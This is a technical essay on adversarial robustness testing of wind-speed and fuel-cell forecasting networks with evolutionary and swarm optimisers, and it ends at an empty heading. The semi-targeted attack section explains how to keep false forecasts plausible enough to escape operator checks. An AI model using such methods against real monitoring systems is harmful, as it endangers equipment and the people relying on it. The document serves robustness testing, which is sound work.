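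Prognostics competitions have long scored the two kinds of error differently. Hu and colleagues use the score from a 2014 fuel-cell challenge to grade their models on unaltered data, but not to guide their search. Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues (2012), in *PRONOSTIA*, had already published the same function for a contest on bearings. If E is the size of the error as a percentage of the true RUL, the score is:

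- 0.5^(E/5) for a late prediction
- 0.5^(E/20) for an early prediction

A perfect prediction scores 1. The score halves for every 5% a prediction is late or every 20% it is early, so a prediction 10% late scores 0.25 and one 10% early scores about 0.71.

A tester could turn this into a fitness function by maximising 1 minus the score. The prediction of 120 cycles, which is 20% late, would have a fitness of 0.94, and the prediction of 75, which is 25% early, would have a fitness of 0.58. The late prediction now correctly ranks higher. An early error must be four times as large as a late one to rank equally.

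This function flattens out as errors grow. A prediction that is 60% late has a fitness of almost 1, hardly more than the 0.94 for one that is 20% late. Once the tester subtracts a similarity penalty, the search may settle on a small perturbation that makes the prediction moderately late and miss others that cause much worse errors. Using the negative base-2 logarithm of the score solves this by making fitness E/5 for late predictions and E/20 for early ones, so a prediction that is 60% late has three times the fitness of one that is 20% late.

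For the fuel cell, such a search would also have to follow the forecast further, to the predicted end of life. Hu and colleagues define end of life as a set loss of voltage, and average the score over five levels of loss from 3.5% to 5.5%. Overpredicting the voltage makes the predicted end of life late, and underpredicting it makes it early. Because the voltage falls slowly, a small error near the threshold can shift the prediction considerably. If the voltage falls by 0.0002 volts an hour, an error of 0.01 volts moves the predicted end of life by 50 hours. The candidate with the largest total voltage error may therefore not have the most dangerous error in remaining useful life (RUL).

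An older score for simulated jet engines, from the contest blog PHM Challenge (2008), has no upper limit. The penalty is exp(d/10) − 1 for a late prediction and exp(d/13) − 1 for an early one, where d is the size of the error in cycles. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, by Ramasso and Saxena, found this score in 10 of the 40 publications it reviewed, more than any other performance measure.

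A search could maximise this penalty directly, but min-max scaling can then hide the differences between less extreme candidates. Predictions that are 20, 30 and 80 cycles late receive penalties of about 6, 19 and 2,980, which scale to 0, 0.004 and 1. The search would barely distinguish 20 cycles from 30 while the 80-cycle candidate was in the population.

### Aiming for a particular wrong answer

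Targeted attacks need an error term that rewards closeness instead of distance. Zhang and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of term, with a sign that is +1 to maximise the distance from the original forecast and −1 to minimise the distance from the target.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, add a semi-targeted goal that lies between the two. They point out that an attack with no target may produce such an unrealistic forecast that operators spot it easily. A semi-targeted attack looks for the largest error within a chosen band:

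fitness = prediction loss − 1000 · (loss for leaving the band)

For an engine with 40 cycles left, a tester might set the band from 60 to 130 cycles. A simple plausibility check would catch a prediction of 900 but not one of 120, so the smaller error could do more harm. The weight of 1,000 heavily penalizes candidates whose predictions fall outside the band, and the fitness function ranks the rest by error alone.

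Heinrich and colleagues optimised these goals with gradients, but a population search could use the same scores. They rated their models' robustness from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), using a measure that combines the damage to the forecast with how close the attacker came to the goal. A network that forecast output for single wind farms from wind-speed series scored above 0.78 under every attack, while one that forecast output for all of Germany from weather maps scored below 0.10. Because the networks differed in both design and inputs, the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone.

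*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes an existing gradient attack, ADJM, that seeks only a higher or only a lower forecast. An extreme target can have the same effect. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* gives the example of a target 100 times the original prediction. If the model outputs one positive number and can't reach such a target, getting closer to it means predicting a higher number.

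Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also mention systematic bias as an attacker's goal. To search for it, a tester could average the signed errors over many windows, so that overpredictions and underpredictions cancel out. Perturbations that push most forecasts the same way would then score highest, even if each error is small.

When the target is close to the true values, an attack can move a forecast towards the target and also make it more accurate. *Fre-CW* sets its target 10% above the true series and judges success by how close the altered forecast comes to it. If the true value is 100 and the target is 110, an attack that raises the forecast from 80 to 105 brings it much closer to the target but also cuts the error from 20 to 5. On one electricity-transformer dataset, the attack reduced the average distance from the target from 0.358 to 0.198. The paper does not report the distance from the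 true values after the attack, so the forecasts may have become more accurate.

### Keeping several trade-offs

With a weighted sum of prediction error and perturbation size, the tester must decide in advance how much extra error justifies a larger perturbation. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which studies image-recognition networks, notes that such sums often need careful tuning to stop one goal from dominating. Multi-objective search instead scores error and size separately and keeps a set of candidates with different trade-offs.

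One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. All four candidates in the earlier table are on the front, because those that cause more error also change the series more. A fifth candidate with a prediction loss of 0.35 and a similarity loss of 0.004 would not be on the front, because Candidate 2 causes more error with a smaller change.

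Dominance depends only on the order of the values, so rescaling them does not change the front, and removing Candidate 4 leaves the other three on it. The front can also contain candidates that a weighted sum would never choose. A candidate with losses of 0.60 and 0.005 would be on the front, but either Candidate 2 or Candidate 3 would score higher at every value of α.

To choose survivors, the search takes the whole Pareto front, then the front of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until the next population is full. It needs another rule to choose within a front. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) favours candidates in less crowded parts of the front. In its attacks, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* orders the candidates in a front at random so that the population doesn't settle on one kind of perturbation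 too early.

A search that keeps the whole Pareto front also keeps some useless candidates. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) puts the unaltered image in the initial population and notes that it would stay on the edge of the front throughout the search. No candidate can have a smaller change than zero. A tester can set a minimum error to exclude such candidates.

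MoEvA2 scores each candidate on how well it fools the classifier, how little it changes the input and how closely it obeys the rules. To succeed, a candidate must meet a threshold on all three, and its rule penalty must be exactly zero. On a neural network that assesses credit requests, MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of examples, compared with 9.85% for a gradient attack that subtracted the rule penalties from a single score. However, the gradient attack could use only some of the penalties directly and had to repair the other violations at each step. The two attacks differ in search method as well as fitness function, so the comparison doesn't show how well a population search with a weighted sum would have done.

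The tester still has to choose a candidate from the front, but can see how prediction loss trades off against similarity loss. If a failure means a prediction loss of at least 0.50, Candidate 3 is the smallest change in the table that causes one. If the similarity loss must not exceed 0.002, Candidate 2 causes the largest error. One search can therefore give approximate answers to both standard forms of the test, which look for the smallest harmful change and the largest error within a limit.

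*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) reduces the front for an image classifier to one number, the adversarial hypervolume, which approximates the area under a curve of the classifier's confidence at each perturbation size. Its purpose is to compare models over a range of sizes instead of at a single limit. A similar number for RUL models could hide reversals like the earlier one between Models A and B, where the limit determined which model was safer.

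## How the optimisers generate new candidates

The genetic algorithm (GA), differential evolution (DE), particle swarm optimisation (PSO) and artificial rabbits optimisation (ARO) can all use the same fitness function and the same limits on the readings. In the formulas below, z = x + δ is a candidate window, and a subscript identifies the candidate. Each formula applies to every reading in the window.

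### Genetic algorithm

A GA begins each round by choosing parents. In tournament selection it picks a few candidates at random, keeps the fittest, and repeats this until it has enough. Larger tournaments favour the best candidates more strongly. Crossover then combines two parents:

child = m · z₁ + (1 − m) · z₂

In crossover, a mask m of ones and zeros, with the same shape as the window, determines which parent supplies each reading in the child. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) describes three common masks. One-point crossover takes everything before a random cut from one parent and everything after it from the other. Two-point crossover takes the readings between two cuts from one parent and the rest from the other. Uniform crossover picks a parent at random for each reading. Mutation then adds a small random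 number to some of the child's readings, which introduces values that neither parent had.

Crossover can damage a time series. The invented example below shows the changes to one sensor over six time steps.

| Time step | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | One-point child | Uniform child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
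| 4 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 6 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Each parent looks like a sensor with a constant calibration error. The one-point child has a jump of 0.02 after step 3, and the uniform child has three such jumps. Over 96 steps, uniform crossover between these parents would produce about 47 jumps on average. If the sensor's reading normally changes by 0.002 per step, even one jump would be conspicuous.

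Mixing two parents' readings within one sensor's series can create jumps. A tester can avoid them by taking each sensor's whole series from one parent, although this may pair a temperature record with a pressure record that doesn't fit it. The tester can also evolve the weights of smooth curves instead of the readings, so that any mixture of weights still gives a smooth perturbation.

### Differential evolution

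Storn and Price published DE in 1997. For each existing candidate, it picks three others at random and builds a mutant from them:

mutant = z₁ + F · (z₂ − z₃)

The scale factor F is usually between 0.4 and 1. If the three candidates have readings of 0.510, 0.506 and 0.498 at some point in the window, and F is 0.5, the mutant's reading is 0.510 + 0.5 × (0.506 − 0.498) = 0.514. The steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as the candidates become more alike. If all the candidates become identical, every difference is zero and the search can't produce new ones.

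The seed cancels out of the difference, so the mutant's perturbation is δ₁ + F · (δ₂ − δ₃). If the three perturbations are smooth, the mutant's is smooth too. The formula also preserves linear relationships between sensors, so if current density equals current divided by a fixed area in all three candidates, it does in the mutant too.

After mutation, DE normally applies a crossover step, which takes each reading from either the mutant or the existing candidate. This can break both the smoothness and the relationships, but a tester can keep them by using the whole mutant. The new window replaces the existing candidate only if its fitness is at least as high, so the best score in the population never falls.

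### Particle swarm optimisation

In PSO, each candidate has a velocity, which is the change it will make to each reading in the next step. The search also stores the best window that each candidate has reached, its personal best pᵢ, and the best window that any candidate has reached, the swarm best b. The update is:

new vᵢ = w · vᵢ + c₁r₁ · (pᵢ − zᵢ) + c₂r₂ · (b − zᵢ)

new zᵢ = zᵢ + new vᵢ

The inertia weight w sets how much of the old velocity carries over. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards each best window, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. In their wind-forecasting attack, Yang and colleagues leave out the inertia weight, which is the same as setting w to 1.

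Suppose a wind speed of 6.00 metres per second may vary by 5%, so its limits are 5.70 and 6.30. One candidate has this reading at 6.10, with a velocity of 0.05. Its personal best is 6.15 and the swarm best is 6.28. With c₁ = c₂ = 2, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.9:

new velocity = 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.424

new reading = 6.10 + 0.424 = 6.524

The new reading is over the limit, so the search clips it to 6.30.

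Clipping corrects the reading but leaves the velocity at 0.424. If the clipped window is the best so far, both bests for this reading become 6.30 and both pulls fall to zero. The velocity stays at 0.424, so the next step overshoots and is clipped to 6.30 again. If neither best changes, the pulls now point downwards, but together they can reduce the velocity by at most 0.34. The velocity remains positive whatever the random numbers are, so the reading stays at the limit for at least one more round. Clipping also sets every value above 6.30 to exactly 6.30, which is why candidates collect at the bounds. Setting the velocity to zero after clipping, or reversing it, lets them leave sooner.

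The results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. Their attacks changed the inputs by an average of 0.97% to 0.98% with a limit of 1%, and by 7.6% to 7.9% with a limit of 10%. But the most damaging candidates may also lie at the bounds. If a forecast rises steadily with each past wind speed, the largest permitted change does the most damage. A tester can check this by moving a clipped reading halfway back towards the seed and querying the model again.

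PSO preserves smoothness only if it uses the same random numbers, r₁ and r₂, for the whole window. Many implementations draw new ones for each reading, which adds jitter. Yang and colleagues' formula does not show which method they used.

### Artificial rabbits optimisation

Liying Wang and four colleagues introduced ARO in 2022. Three of the five restated its equations a year later in a study of vibration in hydroelectric machinery, *Vibration State Identification of Hydraulic Units Based on Improved Artificial Rabbits Optimization* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). ARO has two kinds of move, and an energy factor A decides which one a candidate makes:

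A = 4 · (1 − g/G) · ln(1/r)

Here g is the current round, G is the last round and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If A is greater than 1, the candidate makes the long-range move, called detour foraging. Otherwise it makes the local move, called random hiding. The formula gives a chance of detour foraging of about 78% at the start, 61% halfway through and 8% when a tenth of the run remains. In HERO, the fuel-cell testing method, Hu and colleagues replace the threshold of 1 with an adjustable one, whose value they do not report.

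Detour foraging moves a candidate relative to another one, zⱼ, chosen at random:

new zᵢ = zⱼ + L · c · (zᵢ − zⱼ) + noise

L = (e − e^(((g − 1)/G)²)) · sin(2πr₂)

The mask c selects a random subset of the readings, and the new window copies the other readings from zⱼ. The random step length L sets where each selected reading falls on the line through the two candidates' values. L lies between about −1.72 and 1.72 in the first round, and this range shrinks almost to zero by the last. Because the new window mixes readings from two windows, it can break the continuity of a series, as crossover can.

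The noise term is round(0.5 · (0.05 + r₁)) · n, where n is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rounded part is 0 in 95% of moves, which removes the noise, and 1 in the rest. When noise does appear, it is very large for this kind of test. HERO's main example allows each scaled reading to change by up to 0.03, and noise of this size would push a reading past that limit about 98% of the time.

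Random hiding starts by making a "burrow", a copy of the candidate in which one randomly chosen reading is multiplied by 1 + H. The number H is random and its maximum falls from 1 towards zero during the run. The move is then:

new zᵢ = zᵢ + L · c · (r₄ · burrow − zᵢ)

where r₄ is another random number between 0 and 1. For every selected reading except the one altered in the burrow, this simplifies to:

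new zᵢ = zᵢ · (1 − L · (1 − r₄))

The size of the step therefore depends on the reading's value. If L and r₄ are both 0.5, a reading of 2.00 becomes 1.50, one of 0.02 becomes 0.015, and one of zero can't move. In HERO, the scaled stack voltage can range from about −2.74 to 2.50. A voltage of 2.00 would move to 1.50 and then be clipped to 1.97. This move is supposed to make fine adjustments, but it would send readings far from zero to their limits. Hu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper without printing its update rules, so they may have adapted the rules to avoid this.

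After either move, standard ARO keeps the new window only if it is better than the old one. HERO's published algorithm replaces every candidate in every round without this comparison and returns the best member of the final population, so it can lose a strong perturbation it found earlier.

Hu and colleagues also argue that ARO needs less computation than a GA. For n candidates, G rounds and m variables, they count 2Gnm + 2Gn + n operations for a GA and Gnm + Gn + n for ARO. The terms containing m count arithmetic on the readings, which a GA does twice, for crossover and for mutation. With 300 candidates, 100 rounds and 864 readings, ARO saves about 26 million simple operations, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Both methods still query the model about Gn times, or 30,000 times in this example, and those queries take far longer.

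### Exploration, starting points and restarts

Exploration means trying parts of the search space that the population has not sampled, and exploitation means refining the good candidates it already has. A higher mutation rate in a GA, a larger F in DE or a larger inertia weight in PSO increases exploration. Too much exploration makes the search little better than random sampling. With too little, the population gathers around the first decent perturbation, which may be a local optimum that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away.

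ARO's schedule is meant to balance exploration and exploitation, but Cao and colleagues write that ARO converges slowly and easily gets stuck in local optima. Wang, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Improved multi-strategy artificial rabbits optimization for solving global optimization problems*, add that its exploitation is weak and that the population loses much of its diversity late in the run. Both papers propose improved versions of ARO, so their authors had a reason to stress its flaws, but three of the first paper's authors also helped invent it.

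The starting population also affects the search. Yang and colleagues start every candidate at the seed window, so each candidate's position, its personal best and the swarm best are identical. The pulls towards the two bests are therefore zero, and only the small initial velocities move the candidates in the first round. In a few of their cases, the attacked forecast stayed very close to the normal one, and they suggest poor initialisation as a cause.

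HERO starts from random changes within the permitted limit. This gives more variety, but in a large window random changes mostly cancel out, so the search still has to find changes that move the prediction in the same direction. Suppose a prediction rises by one unit for each of 864 readings raised to the limit. Raising all of them would move the prediction by 864 units, while a typical random candidate would move it by about 17, or 2% of that.

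Restarting from a new population gives the search another chance after a bad start. If one run finds a failure 30% of the time, five independent runs will find at least one about 83% of the time. The runs share the query budget, though, so each is shorter and less likely to succeed. HERO is supposed to add diversity at set intervals, which would act as a partial restart, but its published algorithm contains no step for this.

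Ben Braiek and colleagues start from random points in the allowed region and record every failure the search finds, not just the final best candidate. This suits a tester who wants many examples to learn from. They run both PSO and a GA, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no search method beats another when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Testing prediction models covers only a small part of those problems, so one optimiser may still be consistently better at it.

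### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues write that ARO converges to the best possible adversarial example as the number of rounds goes to infinity. They rely on a theorem from *Minimization by Random Search Techniques* (Solis and Wets, 1981), which has two conditions. For a search that maximises fitness, they are:

- H1: the stored solution never gets worse, and it is at least as good as each new point sampled within the search region.
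- H2: for every part A of the region with a positive volume, the product of [1 − μₖ(A)] over all rounds k is zero.

In H2, μₖ(A) is the probability that the sample in round k lands in A. H2 therefore means that the search cannot miss any part of the region forever. If both conditions hold, the probability that the stored solution is within any chosen margin of the best one approaches 1.

The proof is short, and Solis and Wets themselves call the theorem "rather trivial". Under H1, the search never loses a good enough point once it has sampled one. Under H2, the probability that it has not yet sampled one falls to zero as the search continues.

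Plain random sampling also satisfies both conditions, as long as the tester keeps the best point found so far. If the good part of the region fills a fraction p of its volume, the probability of missing it k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The theorem gives no reason to prefer ARO to drawing perturbations at random.

The convergence guarantee for random sampling also gives no useful rate. Random sampling needs about ln(q)/ln(1 − p) draws to reduce the probability of missing the good region to q, where p is the probability that a single draw lands in it. Suppose a perturbation is good enough when every reading is in the upper half of its permitted range. With four readings, p is 1/16 and 47 draws are enough for a 95% chance of success. With 864 readings, it would take about 4 × 10²⁶⁰ draws. Solis and Wets give the general form of this bound and warn that p is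 seldom known in practice. They also report Dixon's argument that some region always remains unsampled after a finite number of steps, and a smooth function could have its true optimum there.

HERO probably does not meet the conditions anyway. Its published algorithm can lose its best candidate, which breaks H1, and its rescaled fitness scores are another obstacle. Hu and colleagues assert H2 without deriving it from ARO's moves. ARO's step length also shrinks towards zero by a fixed last round, so it is unclear what running it for infinitely many rounds would mean.

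Solis and Wets experimented with a method that picks random starting points, runs a local search from each and keeps the best result. It found the global optimum with the least work on average, which supports using restarts.

### The dispute over animal-inspired algorithms

ARO is one of many optimisation methods described as inspired by natural processes. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) cites a catalogue of more than 250 such methods. It also describes an open letter in which researchers in the field complained of useless metaphors, a lack of novelty, poor experiments and publication in off-topic journals.

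*Comparing Optimization Algorithms Through the Lens of Search Behavior Analysis* (2025) cites Sörensen's 2015 argument that describing an algorithm through a metaphor hides what it does and makes its novelty hard to judge. Kůdela lists cuckoo search, harmony search and the firefly algorithm among the methods that other researchers found to be identical or extremely similar to earlier ones.

The equations of artificial rabbits optimisation (ARO) are easier to relate to other methods without the rabbit metaphor. Detour foraging combines a scaled difference between two candidates with a random choice of where each reading comes from, and differential evolution (DE) already used both ideas in 1997. The hiding move is less familiar, and it is also the one that depends, unusually, on each reading's value.

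Defenders can reply that a silly name doesn't make an algorithm bad. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) accept that some of these methods duplicate older ones, but think the metaphors may hide real improvements. Examining every algorithm by hand would take too long, so they ran 294 implementations on a common set of test functions. ARO also has some good practical results. When Cao and colleagues used several optimisers to tune a classifier of machine vibrations, ordinary ARO beat PSO and came second only to their improved version. However, they were tuning the classifier's penalty and kernel parameters, not hundreds of readings.

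### Centre bias and the pull towards no change

Many standard test functions have their optimum at zero, the centre of the search region. An algorithm that tends to move towards the centre will do very well on them for the wrong reason. In *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, Kůdela found operators that pull candidates towards the centre in seven recent methods. He used a simple test, which he applied again to 90 methods in his 2023 paper.

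Kůdela's test runs each method on 13 functions with 30 variables, then moves each function by 10% of its range and runs the method again. An unbiased method should do about equally well both times. Kůdela divides the error on the moved function by the error on the original and takes the geometric mean of the 13 ratios. He counts a score above 10 as centre bias, and 47 of the 90 methods scored higher than that. The GA scored 1.02, DE and PSO both scored 0.97, and Harris hawks optimisation scored about 162,000.

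*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) found the same problem. Harris hawks optimisation ranked first on centred functions but last on the same functions after they were shifted and rotated, and it finished in the lower half of the ranking on three engineering problems. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had already recommended shifting the optimum for this reason.

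A method that passes Kůdela's test may still have built-in preferences. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) distinguished the fitness function's influence on where an algorithm searches from the influence of the algorithm's own design, and found bias from the design in simple versions of the GA and PSO.

A biased method may still be useful. Kůdela calls further work on such methods "an exercise in futility", but his detailed results for one of them, the Runge Kutta optimiser, are more mixed. Its score was about 74,000, yet it had a lower error than basic DE on 11 of the 13 functions even after they were moved. The optimum was still fairly close to the centre, which may have helped. LSHADE, an improved version of DE with no detectable centre bias, beat it on all 13. Centre bias is not limited to metaphor-based methods, since the inventors of the Runge Kutta optimiser had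 criticised those methods and based theirs on mathematics instead.

ARO was not among the 90 methods. Two others by some of the same inventors, artificial ecosystem-based optimisation and manta ray foraging optimisation, scored about 10 million and 64 million, but a third, atom search optimisation, scored 0.87, so ARO's score can't be inferred from theirs. The evidence for ARO on Zhao's code page, *Artificial Rabbits Optimization (ARO)*, is its performance on 23 test functions and five engineering problems. Cao and colleagues also used 23 functions, and the first 13 match Kůdela's in number and type, so this is probably the standard set in which many optima lie at zero.

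The hiding formula gives a more direct reason to suspect a drift towards zero. If the search works on the perturbation δ instead of the readings, and each change is limited to between −0.03 and 0.03, the centre of the range is zero, which is the unaltered seed. With r₄ = 0.4, a hiding move with L = 0.5 multiplies a change of 0.020 by 0.7, and one with L = −0.5 multiplies it by 1.3. After both moves, in either order, the change is 0.0182, or 9% smaller, even though the moves were equally strong and in opposite directions. The steps also shrink as the perturbation approaches zero. Standard ARO counters this drift by rejecting moves that lower the fitness. The algorithm printed for HERO lacks that comparison, so only its selection of the final best candidate would counter the drift.

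A pull towards zero may cause the search to miss failures that need larger changes, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The perturbations the search finds may also be small because of the optimiser rather than because the model is fragile. If the search works directly on the readings, as HERO's pseudocode suggests, the pull is instead towards a scaled reading of zero, which could be on either side of the seed or far outside the box.

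A tester can check whether an optimiser favours some parts of the box by replacing the fitness function with random numbers. This check is quick because it requires no queries to the model. If the optimiser is unbiased, the best candidates from many runs should be spread evenly across the box. If they cluster near the seed or at the limits, the optimiser is biased towards those regions.

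## Tests on wind forecasting and fuel-cell monitoring

Few published studies have run a population search against a model that forecasts a time series. The two fullest accounts come from Yang and colleagues, who used PSO on wind-speed forecasts, and Hu and colleagues, whose HERO method uses ARO on a fuel-cell monitor. Both found small changes to the readings that made accurate forecasts much worse. Neither study compared its search with random changes of the same size, so it is harder to say how much the optimisers contributed.

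### Wind speeds one to three hours ahead

Yang and colleagues trained separate networks to forecast wind speed one, two and three hours ahead. Each network takes the wind speeds from the past four hours. Two LSTM layers process them in order, an attention layer gives more weight to the most informative parts of the output, and three further layers produce the forecast. They trained the networks on 80% of a public dataset and tested them on the other 20%. The average error on unaltered data was about 0.20 metres per second for the one-hour forecasts and 0.26 for the two- and three-hour forecasts.

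For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues drew 100 windows at random for each network and let the swarm change each reading by up to 1%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how far the forecasts moved on average.

| Horizon | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.8% | 66.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 hours | 15.9% | 75.9% | 136.6% |
| 3 hours | 35.8% | 113.7% | 189.0% |

The one-hour network was the hardest to disturb at every limit. Raising the limit tenfold moved its forecasts about 7.7 times as far and the three-hour forecasts 5.3 times as far. The networks may respond less and less as the changes grow, or the swarm may have searched the larger region less thoroughly. These averages can't separate the two explanations.

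### Percentages and metres per second

An average of percentage changes depends heavily on calm periods. Suppose one forecast rises from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second and another from 10 to 13. The changes are 300% and 30%, which average 165%, although the second forecast changed by twice as many metres per second. Yang and colleagues point out this effect and also report the changes in metres per second for a test in each season with a 5% limit. The last column of the table below divides the average change by the average wind speed, so calm hours don't dominate the result.

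| Season and horizon | Average wind speed (m/s) | Average change in forecast (m/s) | Average of the percentages | Average change ÷ average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, 1 hour | 4.18 | 2.23 | 69% | 53% |
| Summer, 1 hour | 6.54 | 3.02 | 63% | 46% |
| Autumn, 1 hour | 3.39 | 1.72 | 98% | 51% |
| Winter, 1 hour | 2.69 | 1.36 | 69% | 51% |
| Spring, 3 hours | 5.25 | 4.33 | 130% | 83% |
| Summer, 3 hours | 4.15 | 3.65 | 124% | 88% |
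| Autumn, 3 hours | 2.45 | 2.44 | 140% | 99% |
| Winter, 3 hours | 3.81 | 3.38 | 265% | 89% |

The most striking figure, 265% for winter, falls to 89% and no longer stands out. Two-hour forecasts changed by 62% to 73% on the same measure. Average wind speeds differ between horizons in the same season, so the three networks were evidently tested on different windows. Even so, the ratios are consistent enough to support the conclusion that longer forecasts are easier to disturb.

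These are still very large movements for a 5% limit. A forecast that simply repeated the last reading could move by only 5%. If a forecaster adds up past readings with fixed weights that total about 1, and the wind is steady, changing each reading by up to 5% can move the forecast by at most 5% times the sum of the absolute weights. To move the forecast by 50%, that sum must be at least about 10, for example with weights totalling +5.5 on some readings and −4.5 on others. Such a model extrapolates a slight rise between readings into a strong trend, and the worst perturbation raises some readings while lowering others. The networks in the wind study are not linear, but something similar is probably happening. Readers can't check this because the paper prints the altered forecasts without the altered windows.

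The table gives distances from the clean forecast. In spring, the one-hour forecasts moved by 2.23 metres per second, about 11 times their ordinary error. When the ordinary error is this small, measuring from the true wind speed instead would change the averages very little.

Yang and colleagues argue that the damage is greatest in strong winds, because wind power grows with the cube of wind speed. At the spring average of 4.18 metres per second, a forecast 2.23 metres per second too high implies 3.6 times the power, and one too low by the same amount implies about a tenth of it. A turbine's output follows this cubic relationship over only part of its range, because it produces nothing below a starting speed, often around 3 metres per second, and its output levels off in strong winds. Many of the largest percentage errors would therefore hardly change a wind farm's expected output. A tester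 could allow for this by converting each forecast to power before scoring it.

### Gradients and failed searches in the wind study

Yang and colleagues chose PSO because they regard the network as a black box and therefore non-differentiable. But they trained it with Adam, a standard gradient-based method, and the same software can compute the gradient with respect to the input readings. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole model, which contradicts treating it as a black box.

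Gradient methods face one real but small obstacle. The fitness function contains |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, which has a kink at δ = 0, where the search starts. A gradient method can avoid this by taking a small random first step, or by running twice, once to push the forecast up and once to push it down.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the model train several substitutes, keep the most accurate and run the swarm search on it. They did not test this, so their percentages apply to a tester who can query the real model.

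The few searches that barely moved the forecast may have started badly, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or the network may have been robust on those windows. Restarting the searches would help the model's owner find out which. The paper doesn't state the interval between readings, but if it is one hour, each window holds four numbers, and there are only 16 ways to push every reading to its upper or lower limit. Trying all 16 would be a simpler way to check whether the swarm had missed an obvious failure.

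The charts in the paper misleadingly show altered forecasts as continuous lines over two days, although the swarm attacks each window separately. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes this as the usual practice in attacks on forecasters, adopted from work on images. Each point on the line is a possible bad forecast, but the false readings used for neighbouring points can contradict each other, so one altered record of wind speeds would probably not produce the whole line.

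### The fuel-cell monitor

Hu and colleagues published HERO in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* in July 2025. The data come from a 2014 prognostics challenge, in which a stack of five fuel cells ran for 1,020 hours under a current with rapid ripples. The team kept one reading every six minutes, about 10,000 in all, and smoothed them with a moving average.

The model under test, TSTransformer, forecasts the stack's voltage. It is a transformer, a type of network that weighs each part of its input against the others, and it does so at several time scales. Three of HERO's authors had helped to design it, so this is closer to developers testing their own model than to an outside attack. The table compares it with three other networks on unaltered data. The lifetime score is the challenge's measure of remaining useful life (RUL) predictions, where 1 is perfect.

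| Network | Lifetime score | Root mean square error (RMSE) of voltage |
|---|---|---|
| TSTransformer | 0.914 | 0.003 |
| iTransformer | 0.888 | 0.008 |
| LSTM | 0.463 | 0.022 |
| Transformer | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The last two rows show that voltage error and lifetime score are loosely linked. The plain transformer's voltage error is only slightly larger than the LSTM's, but its lifetime score is close to zero.

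### How HERO picks its seeds

HERO spends its search budget on windows that are both typical of the data and likely to be fragile. To measure how typical a window is, it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. HERO's version reads the window with an LSTM, so the compressed form reflects the order of the readings as well as their values. For each training window i it returns a position μᵢ in the compressed space and a spread σᵢ. HERO then estimates the density of the data at any point z:

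density(z) = (1/N) · [K₁(z − μ₁) + K₂(z − μ₂) + … + K_N(z − μ_N)]

Here N is the number of training windows, and each K is a smooth bump whose width is that window's σ. The density is high where many bumps overlap, meaning the record contains many similar windows.

This makes sense if the record is a fair sample of the data the monitor will receive in service, as Hu and colleagues assume. For equipment that wears out, though, windows from the last hours before failure lie at the edge of the record, with similar windows on only one side, so they may get low densities. A late prediction is most dangerous in those windows.

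To measure fragility, HERO computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to every reading in the window and takes the largest absolute value, G. It scales both measures and multiplies them:

seed score = N(G) · N(density)

In this formula, N means scaling to a common range. The windows with the highest scores become the seeds. Because the score is a product, it favours windows that do reasonably well on both measures. For example, a window with scaled values of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.18.

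There is a problem with G when the model predicts a number. If the loss is the squared error, as it is elsewhere in HERO, then for a one-step forecast:

gradient of the loss = 2 · (f(x) − y) · (gradient of f)

The first factor after the 2 is the model's ordinary error on that window. If the prediction for window A is wrong by 0.001 and its steepest gradient is 5, while the prediction for window B is wrong by 0.010 and its steepest gradient is 1, then G is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. B ranks higher, although A's prediction is five times as sensitive to a change in the readings. A window the model predicts perfectly gets a G of zero, however sensitive that prediction is. Ranking by the gradient of f itself would avoid this problem.

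The ranking comes from HDA, an earlier method for image classifiers that Huang, Zhao and colleagues described in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022). Their loss is the difference between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the right class, so its gradient does not vanish just because the classifier is correct. On five image datasets, the correlation between this gradient measure and an independent estimate of robustness ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. Hu and colleagues also cite a strong correlation but do not report one for the fuel-cell model.

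### Is HERO a black-box method?

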